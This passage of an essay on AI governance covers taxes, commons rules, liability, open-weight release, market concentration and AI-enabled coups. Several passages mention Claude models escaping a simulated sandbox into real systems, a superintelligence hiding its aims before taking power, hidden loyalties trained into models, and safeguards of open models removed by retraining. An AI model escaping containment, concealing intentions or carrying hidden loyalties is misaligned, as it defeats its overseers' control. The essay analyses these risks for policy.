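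Suppose, though, that 50 of the users gain $30 instead of $10. They would pay the tax and continue, and the other 950 people would lose $1 each. The tax would raise $999, so dividing it equally among everyone would compensate those 950 people almost exactly. A ban would stop the 50 users as well, and a net gain of $501 would be lost. To set the tax, the government has to know how much harm a use does, but not who gains $10 and who gains $30. Hayek thought a planner could never collect that kind of scattered knowledge.

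But it may misjudge the size of the harm. A tax of $5 would stop nobody, since even the users who gain $10 would still be better off. A tax of $35 would stop everyone, including the 50 users whose use is worth the damage.

Private organisations can charge too. IJCAI-ECAI's *Primary Paper Initiative* (2025) introduced a $100 fee per paper at an international AI conference, waived if none of the paper's authors appears on any other submission. The money supports the reviewers. The organisers say the fee is a response to the growing number of submissions and don't mention AI, but it works like Pigou's tax whatever is causing the growth. If three reviewers spend three hours each on a paper, $100 comes to about $11 an hour, so the fee is probably lower than the cost it is meant to cover.

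arXiv chose a limit instead. Under a rule announced in October 2026, a researcher can submit two papers per calendar month and have three active submissions at a time. UCSF's *NOT-OD-25-132 NIH Announces Proposal limits for AI and Submissions* describes a similar rule at the US National Institutes of Health, which accepts at most six grant applications a year from each lead investigator. Limits are easy to run because nobody has to work out what a submission costs. But they hold back a prolific author of good papers as much as a spammer, whereas a fee favours well-funded laboratories over poor ones.

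Neither would suit curl, where a flat fee would discourage people from reporting real flaws. A refundable deposit might work better. If reporters paid $50 and got it back for a real bug, someone right 1 percent of the time would lose an average of $49.50 per report, while someone right 90 percent of the time would lose $5. The project had already tried paying for good reports, but the payments attracted people who hoped to get lucky with an invented flaw.

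### Rules that users make for themselves

Many economists expected people who share a pasture or a fishery to ruin it unless they sold it off or handed it to the state. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Elinor Ostrom described communities that had avoided this, some for centuries, and others that had failed.

The Swiss village of Törbel adopted a rule in 1517 that nobody could send more cows to the shared summer pasture than he could feed through the winter. The rule was easy to check, and it tied what a villager took from the pasture to the hay he could produce himself. The official who fined offenders kept half of each fine, which gave him a reason to look for them. In Alanya, on the Turkish coast, fishers drew lots for fishing spots each September and moved one spot along every day, so that everyone got a turn at the best ones. A fisher who had a good spot would chase off anyone who tried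 to take it, so the system needed hardly any policing.

From such cases Ostrom drew eight principles that lasting arrangements tended to share:

- There are clear boundaries around the resource and the group that may use it.
- The rules fit local conditions.
- Most of the people whom the rules affect can help to change them.
- Monitors answer to the users or are users themselves.
- Penalties start small and grow with repeated offences.
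- The users have a cheap way to settle disputes.
- The government lets them make their own rules.
- Larger systems consist of smaller groups nested inside bigger ones.

Some of the new rules in science look a lot like Törbel's. ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, found that about 20 percent of its 2026 submissions had no author qualified to review other people's papers. For 2027 it allows each author at most one such paper. Authors who submit several papers therefore need a coauthor who can review on all but one of them, just as the villagers had to supply hay. arXiv has restricted who can submit by requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an existing one, and since May 2026 it has threatened a one-year ban for submitting careless AI-written work.

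These rules leave each researcher free to decide how to use AI, so they suit decentralised use better than a central regulator would. But Ostrom's communities had between about 50 and 15,000 members, who depended heavily on the resource and expected to stay. Researchers in one field somewhat resemble them, because they need each other's good opinion for years. An applicant who sends 500 letters to companies he has never heard of has much less reason to care what they think of him. Nesting small groups within larger ones could extend Ostrom's approach to bigger populations, but each group would still need to know who its members were.

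### Making people pay for the damage

A court can also make whoever caused harm pay for it afterwards. A company that expects to pay for all the harm it does will take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, without being told which ones to take. Liability can't do much for the 1,000 users, since nobody will sue over two cents, but it works better for large losses with a clear cause.

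Lawyers disagree about who should be liable for what an AI agent does. Under a negligence rule, a person or company pays only after failing to take reasonable care, so courts have to decide what reasonable care means for a technology that keeps changing. Under strict liability, the company pays even if it was careful. A 2024 European Union directive extends product liability to software and its later updates. Shahidi and colleagues describe it as the most advanced attempt so far to address the question.

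Insurance can make liability affect decisions sooner, because an insurer that charges careful companies less gives them a reason to be careful this year. To do so, the insurer has to see how careful they are, which the insurer of the drinking drivers couldn't. It also needs a record of past accidents to estimate the risk, and new uses of AI don't have much of one.

Liability also depends on whoever causes the harm being able to pay for it. Legal scholars use the term "judgment-proof" for a party that has too little money to pay. Suppose a company owns $1 million and does something with AI that has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a $1 billion loss. It could reduce the chance to 0.1 percent by spending $100,000 a year.

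| | Without the precaution | With the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the loss each year | 1% | 0.1% |
| Average harm to others per year | $10 million | $1 million |
| Average payment if the company could pay in full | $10 million | $1 million |
| Average payment with assets of $1 million | $10,000 | $1,000 |

The precaution would save other people $9 million a year on average, but it would save the company only $9,000, so the company doesn't buy it. The company has no reason to buy $1 billion of insurance either, because the policy would cover losses the company would never have to pay. A rich company can deliberately put itself in the same position by moving a risky activity into a subsidiary with few assets. Even the largest provider is judgment-proof against a catastrophe that costs more than the provider owns.

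A government could require companies to be insured for the full $1 billion. Ignoring the insurer's own costs, the premium would be about $10 million a year without the precaution and $1 million with it, so the company would have a strong reason to take the precaution. If it couldn't earn enough to pay the lower premium, it would have to stop, as it should, because the activity would do more harm on average than it was worth. But a small firm may struggle to find an insurer willing to cover the risk, even if its activity is worthwhile.

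American nuclear power companies solve part of this problem together. Each must carry private insurance and contribute to a common fund if any reactor in the country has a serious accident, so each has a reason to care how well the others run their plants. This is practical because there are few reactors and everyone knows where they are.

Decentralised use tends to make the judgment-proof problem worse. If a closed model causes damage, the victim may be able to sue a provider worth billions of dollars. If a modified open-weight model causes damage, the victim may not be able to find the person who modified it, and the user who ran it may have too little money to pay for the damage. A law could hold the original provider liable instead, since it has the money. But that provider can't control the copies, so its surest way to avoid paying would be to stop publishing weights.

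## Harms that are unbounded or cannot be undone

When a merchant's ship sinks, he loses his cargo and other captains learn where the rocks are. This is why markets can tolerate many mistakes. Suppose a thousand firms each try a new use of AI that has a 1 percent chance of ruining the firm that tries it. About ten fail, and the other 990 learn what to avoid. If each trial instead had a 1 percent chance of ruining all thousand firms, their chance of surviving all the trials would be 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000.

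Suppose a billion people use AI, and each has a one-in-a-billion chance per year of doing something with it that harms everyone. The chance that at least one of them does so in a given year is 1 − (1 − 1/10⁹)^(10⁹), or about 63 percent. If each person's chance were ten times smaller, the yearly chance would drop to just under 10 percent, but the chance over ten years would still be about 63 percent.

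Averages describe ordinary losses well. If each of the billion users has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of losing $1,000 through bad advice, about a million will lose it, and in most years the total will be within 0.2 percent of $1 billion, which an insurer can plan for. Acts that harm everyone also have an average, one per year, but it is little use for planning if nobody can recover from the first one.

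In 2015, Altman told Levy that most humans are good. He was probably right about the average user, but even if only one user in a billion is bad, the others may not get a second chance if they fail to stop that person from doing irreversible harm.

### Easy nukes

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back, because they can't uninvent a technology.

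His example begins with the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a metal object and some glass had been enough. Szilard couldn't have persuaded many colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them would have spread the secret. A government could close the physics departments, but the students would try to guess what the danger was. It could confiscate glass and batteries, but people would hide some. In the scenario Bostrom calls optimistic, extortionists, nihilists and people who wanted to see what would happen would destroy many cities, and the survivors would live without electricity or glass, under constant police raids.

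The hypothesis itself is that continued technological progress will at some point "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless the world first leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition has three features:

- States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns.
- No institution can reliably solve global problems when vital national interests are at stake.
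- People have very varied motives, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's people, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

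A technology can be dangerous because it is very easy to use or because it is very destructive. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If they could instead make a pathogen in that time that kills billions from a single release, Bostrom expects civilisation would probably end within a few years.

Making people nicer would reduce the risk only slightly. Nobody knows how many destructive people it would take to cause a disaster with a given technology. Suppose the number is equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale spanning six powers of ten. Halving the apocalyptic residual covers only 0.3 of one power of ten, so it lowers the chance of disaster by about 5 percentage points, in line with Bostrom's rough estimate that it would remove 5 or 10 percent of the risk.

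### Watching everybody

Bostrom's general remedy is extremely effective policing combined with strong global governance. He imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones around their neck. AI interprets the recordings as they arrive and alerts a human officer to anything suspicious. At about $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1 percent of world output. Global governance would also be necessary, because a fatal pathogen could come from a single state that refused to monitor its citizens.

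He acknowledges that such a system could protect despots, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He doesn't say whether the benefits outweigh these risks. But he argues against waiting until the threat it is meant to prevent is plain, because the surveillance would take years to build and there might be only hours or days of warning.

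The economist Robin Hanson replied in a blog post, also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, that Bostrom had looked for new benefits of strong governance without looking equally hard for new harms. Hanson doubted that small groups were becoming able to do more damage, because he had never seen data showing such a trend. He quoted Anders Sandberg, one of Bostrom's colleagues, who had looked in 2018 and found no strong trend. Hanson also worried that "bad cases make bad law", because unlikely but extreme scenarios can support less government as easily as more.

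Hanson's point about the data seems fair, and it weakens the case for putting cameras around people's necks now, but it can't show that the urn contains no black ball. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) describes a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands of magnesium, each grain thinly coated in oxide. Its inhabitants have never seen a fire, so their data would look excellent. But once they know enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and a very hot spark, one of them can set the whole surface alight.

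Nielsen also notes that whether something is catastrophic depends partly on conditions that people may be able to change. A virus causes a pandemic only if existing immune systems can't cope with it, so vaccines and better ventilation could make the world less vulnerable without surveillance.

Bostrom also makes more modest proposals, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that not everybody can buy a synthesis machine. This resembles keeping an AI model closed instead of releasing its weights. The DNA proposal is much easier to defend than the freedom tag because it restricts one dangerous tool without monitoring people in their homes.

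### Ten people who mean well

People who want the best for everyone can also do irreversible harm. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy Australian landowner, imported a dozen or two rabbits, reportedly saying that a few "could do little harm". Many others could have released rabbits but hadn't. The descendants of Austin's rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why an action that affects everybody happens more often than it should when any one person can take it. In the paper's model, each of N people estimates the action's value honestly, with some random error, and acts if the estimate is positive.

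Suppose the action's true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A person acts by mistake if she overestimates the value by more than 1, which happens about 16 percent of the time. The chance that all N people hold back is 0.841^N, so the chance that somebody acts is 1 − 0.841^N:

| People able to act | Chance that somebody does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 4 | 50% |
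| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

If going ahead required six votes from the same ten people, they would go ahead only about 0.2 percent of the time. Without a vote, the most optimistic person decides for everyone, even though the group's judgment is good on the whole.

Independent judgments make a crowd's average more accurate, but they do harm here because one person's mistake determines the outcome for everyone. If all ten people asked the same AI model and accepted its estimate, the chance of a mistake would fall back to 16 percent.

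Publishing a model's weights is close to this situation. If ten companies have equally capable models and nine think publishing would be too dangerous, the tenth can still publish on its own. The companies also have money at stake, which the theoretical model leaves out and which could make them more or less likely to publish.

Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that people share what they know before acting. They also suggest that people discount their own optimism, as a sensible bidder at an auction does. In one version of the model, each of four people should act only if she estimates the value at more than 1. People can also accept a group decision they disagree with. In 1974 a large group of American biologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until a conference at Asilomar the following year settled on guidelines.

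Bostrom and colleagues admit that history doesn't clearly favour conformity. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, though most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds Harriet Tubman and the physician Ignaz Semmelweis as examples of people who were right to act alone. It argues that most fields already have far too much deference, and that in areas such as weapons technology, the dangers are widely understood and altruists acting alone are at most a minor factor.

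The post is persuasive about most fields but less so about open weights, where well-meaning people disagree on this point. The Chinese company Z.ai presented a model with strong hacking skills as useful to defenders. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) quotes the company as saying that an open world "must also have an open shield".

### Decisions that nobody can take back

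Once a company has published a model's weights, it can't withdraw them as OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of ChatGPT, just as Austin couldn't collect his rabbits. According to an MIT Technology Review article summarised in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), researchers have found it surprisingly easy to retrain a safe open model to obey harmful requests. The US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, notes in its assessment of another Z.ai model, GLM-5.2, that people who run a model on their own computers can get around its safeguards, however well those safeguards resist clever prompts.

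Economists call the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision "quasi-option value". Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a piece of wilderness when nobody yet knows how valuable it will be. People who wait may learn more and can still build later, but they can't get the wilderness back once they have built on it. The OECD lists three conditions for quasi-option value: uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn.

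The same reasoning applies to publishing a model's weights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model has an 80 percent chance of being harmless. Publishing the weights would benefit the world by 10 points if the model is harmless and harm it by 30 points otherwise. Six months of testing would show whether the model is harmless, but if it is, the delay would reduce the benefit by one point.

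| | Harmless (80%) | Harmful (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 10 | −30 | 2 |
| Test first, then decide | 9 | 0 | 7.2 |
| Publish now, if recall were possible | 10 | −3 | 7.4 |

Publishing now has a positive average, so a company that compared it only with never publishing would go ahead, but testing first is much better. In the last row, the company can withdraw a harmful model after it has done 3 points of damage, much as it could withdraw ordinary software. Publishing at once and learning from experience is then slightly better than testing first, which is why this habit from ordinary software doesn't suit models that can't be withdrawn.

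*Quasi-Option Value* (Hanemann, 1985) points out that Arrow and Fisher's result assumes that information arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. This is only partly true for AI, because supporters of open weights expect outsiders to find flaws, and outsiders can't study weights they don't have. Waiting is also worth less if a rival is about to publish something similar.

Staged release is a compromise in which a model starts out closed and becomes more accessible as testers gain confidence in it. The company learns from outsiders while it can still decide against wider release.

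### Two attempts at caution

Z.ai tried a short version of this in August 2026 with its model GLM-5.3. It delayed publishing the weights by two weeks and gave selected security partners access in controlled environments while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. Gabriel Wagner of the consultancy Concordia AI believed that no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before (Baptista and Chen, Reuters).

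Z.ai had reason for caution. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the model scored 54.4 percent on a test of attacking hardened software, compared with 24.4 percent for its predecessor. Z.ai had trained the model to find flaws, but its ability to exploit them grew more than the company intended. OpenAI had signed the July statement in favour of open weights, but its president, Greg Brockman, now warned that open models with such skills could "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

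The partners had two weeks to fix some flaws before attackers got the same tool. But in the table above, testing is valuable only because the company might decide not to publish. If it will publish on a fixed date whatever the tests find, most of that value disappears.

In October, before publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks (Baptista, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, 2026). It removed cybersecurity material from the training text and from the tasks the model practised on (InternetUA, *Щоб не озброїти хакерів*, 2026). On the company's own hacking test, the filtered model scored 81 percent, compared with 90.5 percent for a version without the filtering.

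Filtering has an advantage over Z.ai's delay because it doesn't expire. Someone who downloads the model can't restore the missing skill just by removing a refusal, and has to find suitable material and retrain the model on it. But filtering removed only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model, which scored 33 percent according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. If the test scores carried over to real targets, an attacker who tried two targets would break into at least one 96 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent without the filtering.

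Moonshot says it aims not to publish the weights of a model that is better at cyberattacks than any existing AI. That promise is weak in a fast-moving field, because each time a closed model becomes the best yet at hacking, the promise allows Moonshot to publish a more dangerous model than before.

### Alexander's case against open AI, and his change of mind

Scott Alexander's 2015 essay on Slate Star Codex opens with a parable set in the 1920s, in which some worried elites fear that the first nation to build an atomic bomb will rule the world. Their physicists find a way to make one from the parts of a Model T engine, but a small mistake in building it will usually blow up a whole hemisphere. The elites mail the instructions to every household so that no country can have a monopoly, and within a week both hemispheres are destroyed.

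Alexander argued that openness lets "the most careless person in the world" set the pace. Altman had been asked about Dr. Evil, but Alexander thought it more useful to compare Dr. Good, who tests his AI until he is sure it is safe, with Dr. Amoral, who wants to finish first and is faster because he skips the tests. Dr. Good's best hope is to attract the top researchers and get far ahead, but if he then publishes his work, Dr. Amoral can download it and switch it on.

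The argument assumed a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from modest ability to far beyond human ability too quickly for anyone to adjust. It also assumed that powerful AI would be hard to control. Google can correct its maps if they send a driver over a cliff, but an AI more capable than its makers might resist being corrected. Alexander accepted that spreading AI widely would make sense if progress were slow and control easy.

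In August 2026, a month after the joint statement on open weights, Alexander (2026) declared himself neutral in *Open Questions On Open Weights*. He wrote that in OpenAI's early days, he and others had imagined AI as a set of algorithms that would let anyone who obtained them become a leading laboratory. But training turned out to need enormous computing power, so in his view people who download a model today can use it but not improve on it.

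GLM-5.3 casts some doubt on this. Z.ai made it entirely by further training GLM-5.2, whose weights were already public under a licence that lets anyone modify them. Another well-equipped company could have done the same. Alexander is right that a hobbyist probably couldn't, so there are still far fewer potential Dr. Amorals than he feared in 2015.

He had also come to appreciate the benefits of open weights, which let people own their AI and not have to use it on a company's terms. He compared this to being free yeomen instead of corporate serfs.

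His main reason for not seeking a ban, however, was political. He thinks the public hates preparing for disasters but is eager to react, or overreact, once one has happened, and he cites the September 11 attacks and COVID. He argues that campaigning against open weights now would fail and use up all of AI safety advocates' goodwill, whereas governments would act without much urging after a first small disaster. He concludes that advocates should press for early action only where acting after such a disaster would be too late.

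### Would a small disaster come first?

Hacking fits Alexander's argument best. Criminals already hack hundreds of people every day, so people would notice an increase, and the early losses would be survivable. He expects billions of dollars in damage, some lawsuits and then a panic in which governments ban open weights, long before the internet collapses. Some of the reaction has already begun. The week before Moonshot's announcement, China proposed banning exports of technology that uses AI to generate malware.

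The early open models were also limited. TechInformed reports that in a joint British and American evaluation, Kimi K3 did not manage to run code of its choice in any of 41 tasks involving Chrome's JavaScript engine. The strongest closed models, with their safeguards off, did so in an average of 20.

But a ban would stop only future models. Everybody who had downloaded earlier ones would still have them, so the argument works only if society can survive whatever the last model published before the ban can do. It can probably survive hacking, because programmers can improve the targeted software every week, while a published model gets no better at hacking unless somebody retrains it.

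Governments may also draw a different lesson from the first disaster, that such an AI is worth having. A government that sees what an AI can do to an enemy's power grid may well want one. Hiroshima showed very clearly what an atomic bomb could do. As Bostrom recounts, many of the scientists who had built the bomb then favoured international control, but they had little influence. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years later, and the superpowers' combined arsenals eventually peaked at some 70,000 warheads.

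Biological attacks are a harder case. Alexander notes that most bioterrorists have been incompetent. In Wikipedia's list of attacks by non-state groups, the median attack killed no one, and agents such as anthrax and ricin don't spread from person to person. He expects AI to make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, and governments to panic when someone kills two people instead of one.

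He concedes that the strongest counterargument is about timing. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack between the doubling and the thousandfold increase. How likely this is depends on the length of that interval and how often people try. If attempts happen at random, these are the chances of getting no warning at all:

| Time from doubling to thousandfold | One attempt every five years | One attempt a year |
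|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 55% | 5% |
| 1 year | 82% | 37% |
| 6 months | 90% | 61% |

Alexander answers that AI will make attempts more common and more deadly, which would move the world from the middle column towards the right-hand one. This shift helps a lot if the interval is three years, but much less if it is six months. Even an attempt may not serve as a warning, because an attack that would have killed no one still kills no one if AI doubles its death toll, and investigators would have to discover that AI had helped.

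His other answer is that hacking alone will alarm people enough to bring about a ban. It might, but the ban would have to come before anyone published a model that could help make a contagious pathogen. Nobody can protect human bodies from a new pathogen as quickly as they can patch software, so the last model published before the ban matters far more for pathogens than for hacking. The best protection may be controls on DNA synthesis, like those Bostrom proposes, because they would still work after the model's weights were public.

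Alexander agrees that waiting would be foolish in the case of AI takeover. A superintelligent AI that meant to seize power would hide its intentions until it was ready, as Japan did before Pearl Harbor, and would be less likely than Japan to miscalculate. Research into aligning it may also take years. He therefore wants early action, but not a campaign against open weights. Nobody yet knows how to align even closed models, so open ones aren't undermining an existing solution. If companies do find one, he expects their aligned models to be about six months ahead of the open ones, and to use that time to warn people and prepare. Six months is a short lead, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the gap between closed and open models was shrinking, at least in hacking.

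Before AI systems become good at hiding, their clumsy failures may still alert people while the damage is small. In four incidents in 2026, for example, Claude models that were supposed to be in a sealed simulation got into real computer systems. Anthropic searched its records for similar cases, using Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged, and found no others as serious. But the developer of an open-weight model can't search this way for failures in copies that other people run, because it doesn't have the transcripts.

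## Whether many users means many holders of power

The market argument also needs control over AI to stay in many hands, which a billion users don't guarantee.

Users decide what to ask and where to spend their money, and those with a copy of an open-weight model can retrain it. The provider of a closed model can change its behaviour for everybody within a day or so, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the flattering version of ChatGPT. Providers in turn depend on whoever supplies the hardware. Nvidia designs most of the chips that AI companies buy, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google run the largest cloud services, which rent out computing power. The cloud companies can refuse to run another company's model, though they can't rewrite it. A government can overrule all of them, as the United States did when it pulled Fable 5 in June 2026.

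### Where the 88 percent comes from

By one estimate, three providers hold about 88 percent of enterprise AI use in the United States: Anthropic with 40 percent, OpenAI with 27 and Google with 21. The estimate comes from *2025* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), a yearly report by the investment firm Menlo Ventures. Menlo asked 495 decision-makers at American companies that already used AI how much of their AI work ran on each model. It then weighted the answers by the scale of each company's AI applications and compared the result with public financial figures.

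The estimate covers only requests that companies' own software sends to a model, and leaves out subscriptions such as ChatGPT Enterprise. Menlo calls it a share of usage, but according to a footnote it approximates dollars spent.

Menlo has invested in Anthropic, the company it ranks first, and discloses this in the report. The following month Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI, published a rival survey, *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026). It covered executives at 100 very large companies and put OpenAI first, with about 56 percent of spending. A difference in coverage could explain why each investor found the company it had backed in the lead, without either having cheated. Wang and colleagues left out AI coding start-ups, while Menlo counted start-ups, and coding is Anthropic's best market. In both surveys a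 few companies dominate, which Wang and colleagues call "an emerging oligopoly".

Menlo Ventures' next report, *2026* (2026), puts Anthropic's share of the same kind of spending at 55 percent, OpenAI's at 31 percent and Google's at 9 percent. Their combined share is now 95 percent, up from 88 percent a year earlier.

The US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1* measures concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the firms' percentage market shares. A market with one firm scores 100², or 10,000, and a market split equally among ten firms scores 1,000. The department considers a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

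| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 40% | 27% | 21% | 2,770 |
| 2026 | 55% | 31% | 9% | 4,067 |

The remaining firms would add at most 144 points in 2025 and 25 in 2026, even if one firm held all of the remaining share. Since n equal firms score 10,000/n, the market was about as concentrated as one with 3.6 equal firms in 2025 and 2.5 in 2026. If Wang and colleagues' survey is the better one, OpenAI's share alone contributes 3,136 points.

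### Few sellers, but real competition

A high score doesn't prove that the leaders are exploiting anyone. OpenAI's share of this market fell from 50 percent at the end of 2023 to 25 percent by the middle of 2025, according to Menlo Ventures' *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* (2025). Prices are also falling. The finance company Ramp tracks what American businesses spend through its cards and invoices, and its *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reports that the price of a million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) had dropped 41 percent from its peak in March.

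Many businesses buy AI from more than one provider. Kharazian (2026) reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that 44.8 percent of businesses on Ramp paid Anthropic in October 2026 and 40.6 percent paid OpenAI. Only 56.8 percent paid for any AI, so at least 28.6 percent, or about half of the buyers, must have paid both.

It is less clear how easily a customer can leave. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* describes the cost of switching between coding models as minimal, whereas Wang and colleagues think switching costs are rising. Menlo found in 2025 that only 11 percent of teams had changed provider in the past year. OpenAI's share could still halve because the market was growing so fast. If a provider has 50 percent of a market that then grows fivefold, and its customers all stay and spend the same amount but it wins none of the new business, its share falls to 10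 percent.

The competition looks real, and customers benefit from it, but they are choosing between two or three companies' rules about what AI may do. If Anthropic and OpenAI both forbid some lawful use, whether by choice or under government pressure, customers can't get it from the providers of 86 percent of this market.

### A coup with fewer accomplices

Concentrating control of AI is not reliably safe either, and its worst failures may be as hard to undo as the release of a dangerous model. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) describe how a small group, or even one person, could seize power using future AI systems that surpass the top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. They think the people most likely to try this are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects, and that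 even an established democracy could fall.

Even dictators need other people. As *AI-enabled coups* points out, military force takes personnel and governments act through civil servants. Suppose a plot needs 100 people, each with a 5 percent chance of refusing and raising the alarm. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody does so is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 percent. Now suppose that 100 copies of one AI model do the work instead. They are likely to make the same choice, for the same reason that users of one model tend to make the same mistake. If the model has a 5 percent chance of refusing, the plot has a 95 percent chance of going ahead, and a plotter who controls the training can raise that chance further.

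He might do this openly, by making an organisation's AI workforce loyal to its leader. Or he could hide the loyalty in a model that other people install, perhaps in an army's equipment. He could also keep the strongest capabilities to himself until he was ready. Davidson and colleagues recommend rules against misuse, audits for hidden loyalties, and sharing the most advanced systems with several parties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers.

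Whether several providers help depends on how the government connects their systems. Say there are three providers and a plotter has a 10 percent chance of corrupting each one. If he needs all three, his chance of success is 0.1 percent. If he needs only one, it is about 27 percent, which is higher than the 10 percent he would have against a single provider. A government that hires several providers would also want their systems to be able to block each other.

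These safeguards are a modest kind of decentralisation. They need perhaps a handful of independent holders of power, such as a rival company, a legislature and a court with its own experts, and a billion users add very little. Publishing a model's weights would permanently end exclusive access to it, but would also make it available to people who want to misuse it. Publication would also do little to stop a plotter inside a leading laboratory, who would presumably use the newest model months before outsiders had one as good.

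All of this concerns AI that doesn't fully exist yet, so the size of the risk is largely a matter of judgment. But the point about accomplices seems hard to dispute. Plots have often failed because somebody refused to go along, and replacing those people with obedient software removes a natural protection.

### What a dissident can run

Activists in authoritarian countries already face a government with too much power. In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, an essay for the Journal of Democracy, Gladstein (2026) argues that open-weight models are the only AI models these activists can use safely. His example is a dissident, perhaps in Iran, planning a protest. If she asks ChatGPT or Claude for help, the provider can read her questions. A government can then demand the records, or a spy or rogue employee can steal them. If she runs a model on her own computer, no provider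 has records of her questions.

Closed models also generally require a credit card from a bank the provider trusts, which Gladstein says excludes billions of people. Through the Human Rights Foundation, he has spent two years helping activists use AI. He reports that some of them have used AI agents to build online museums for political prisoners, apps for the families of jailed dissidents, and ways to communicate when the internet is down.

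The secret police can download the same model. Gladstein writes that China already uses AI for surveillance and censorship on an unprecedented scale. But he describes activists as having plenty of ideas and hardly any staff, so an AI assistant may well help them more than it helps a ministry with thousands of employees. His evidence is his own experience, and he gives no count of activists helped or harmed.

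He also concedes that a model small enough for a phone is too weak to run the agents that activists need. Better models need expensive hardware. Suppose an open-weight model has a trillion parameters, each stored in half a byte. It needs 500 gigabytes of memory, and an ordinary laptop has 16 or 32. Four data-centre chips with 140 gigabytes each could hold it, and if they cost $30,000 apiece, the total is $120,000, not including electricity. A thousand activists could share the machine for $120 each, but then whoever runs it may be able to read their questions, and the police would need to raid only one place.

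Even the supply of free models is partly centralised. Many people download them from Hugging Face, which Gladstein says now belongs to Nvidia. Nvidia can't take back the copies people already have, which they can pass on, but it could make new copies harder to find.

Few businesses have used this freedom so far. Ramp estimates that at most 6.4 percent of the businesses that buy AI use open-weight models. By Menlo Ventures' count, these models account for 19 percent of usage but only 4 percent of spending, which implies that a unit of use costs between five and six times as much on a closed model. Open weights may restrain the big providers more than one would expect from these numbers, because a customer who could switch to a cheap alternative can bargain even if she stays.

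### Who pays for the next model

The computer scientist Boaz Barak agrees with advocates of open weights that open weights spread power. In July 2026 the policy analyst Dean Ball argued nearly the opposite, that open weights weaken the case for private investment in AI and so lead to the state providing AI.

Ball's worry rests on the economics of things that cost a lot to create and little to copy. Suppose a company spends $1 billion to train a model and can sell 3 billion units of use, each of which costs $1 to supply. If it keeps the weights and charges $1.50 per unit, it earns $1.5 billion above its running costs, which covers the training. If it publishes the weights, rivals who paid nothing for the training can charge $1.05. Even if the company matched that price and kept every customer, it would earn only $150 million above its running costs, $850 million less than it spent on training.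 Investors who expect this won't fund the next model. If the public still wants one, the government may have to pay for it, and whoever pays can decide what the model learns to do.

Investors haven't been deterred yet. Menlo found that open-weight models' share of usage rose from 11 to 19 percent in a year, while the leading laboratories' share of business spending on AI rose from 50 to 69 percent. Every dollar spent on developing models brought in $1.70 of revenue. That isn't profit, since providers also have to pay to run the models, and Menlo has an interest in reporting good news. Nvidia and other hardware sellers have their own reasons to keep funding open models. Still, companies can charge a premium for closed models partly because those models are ahead. If open models caught up, Ball's argument would be much stronger.

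He and Barak may both be right, because one effect concerns who can run an existing model and the other who will pay for the next one. The state might also pay for a model without controlling how people use it. If a government funded a model and published the weights, it would have a lot of influence over the training, but it couldn't read what a dissident asked her own copy.

### Wants with money behind them

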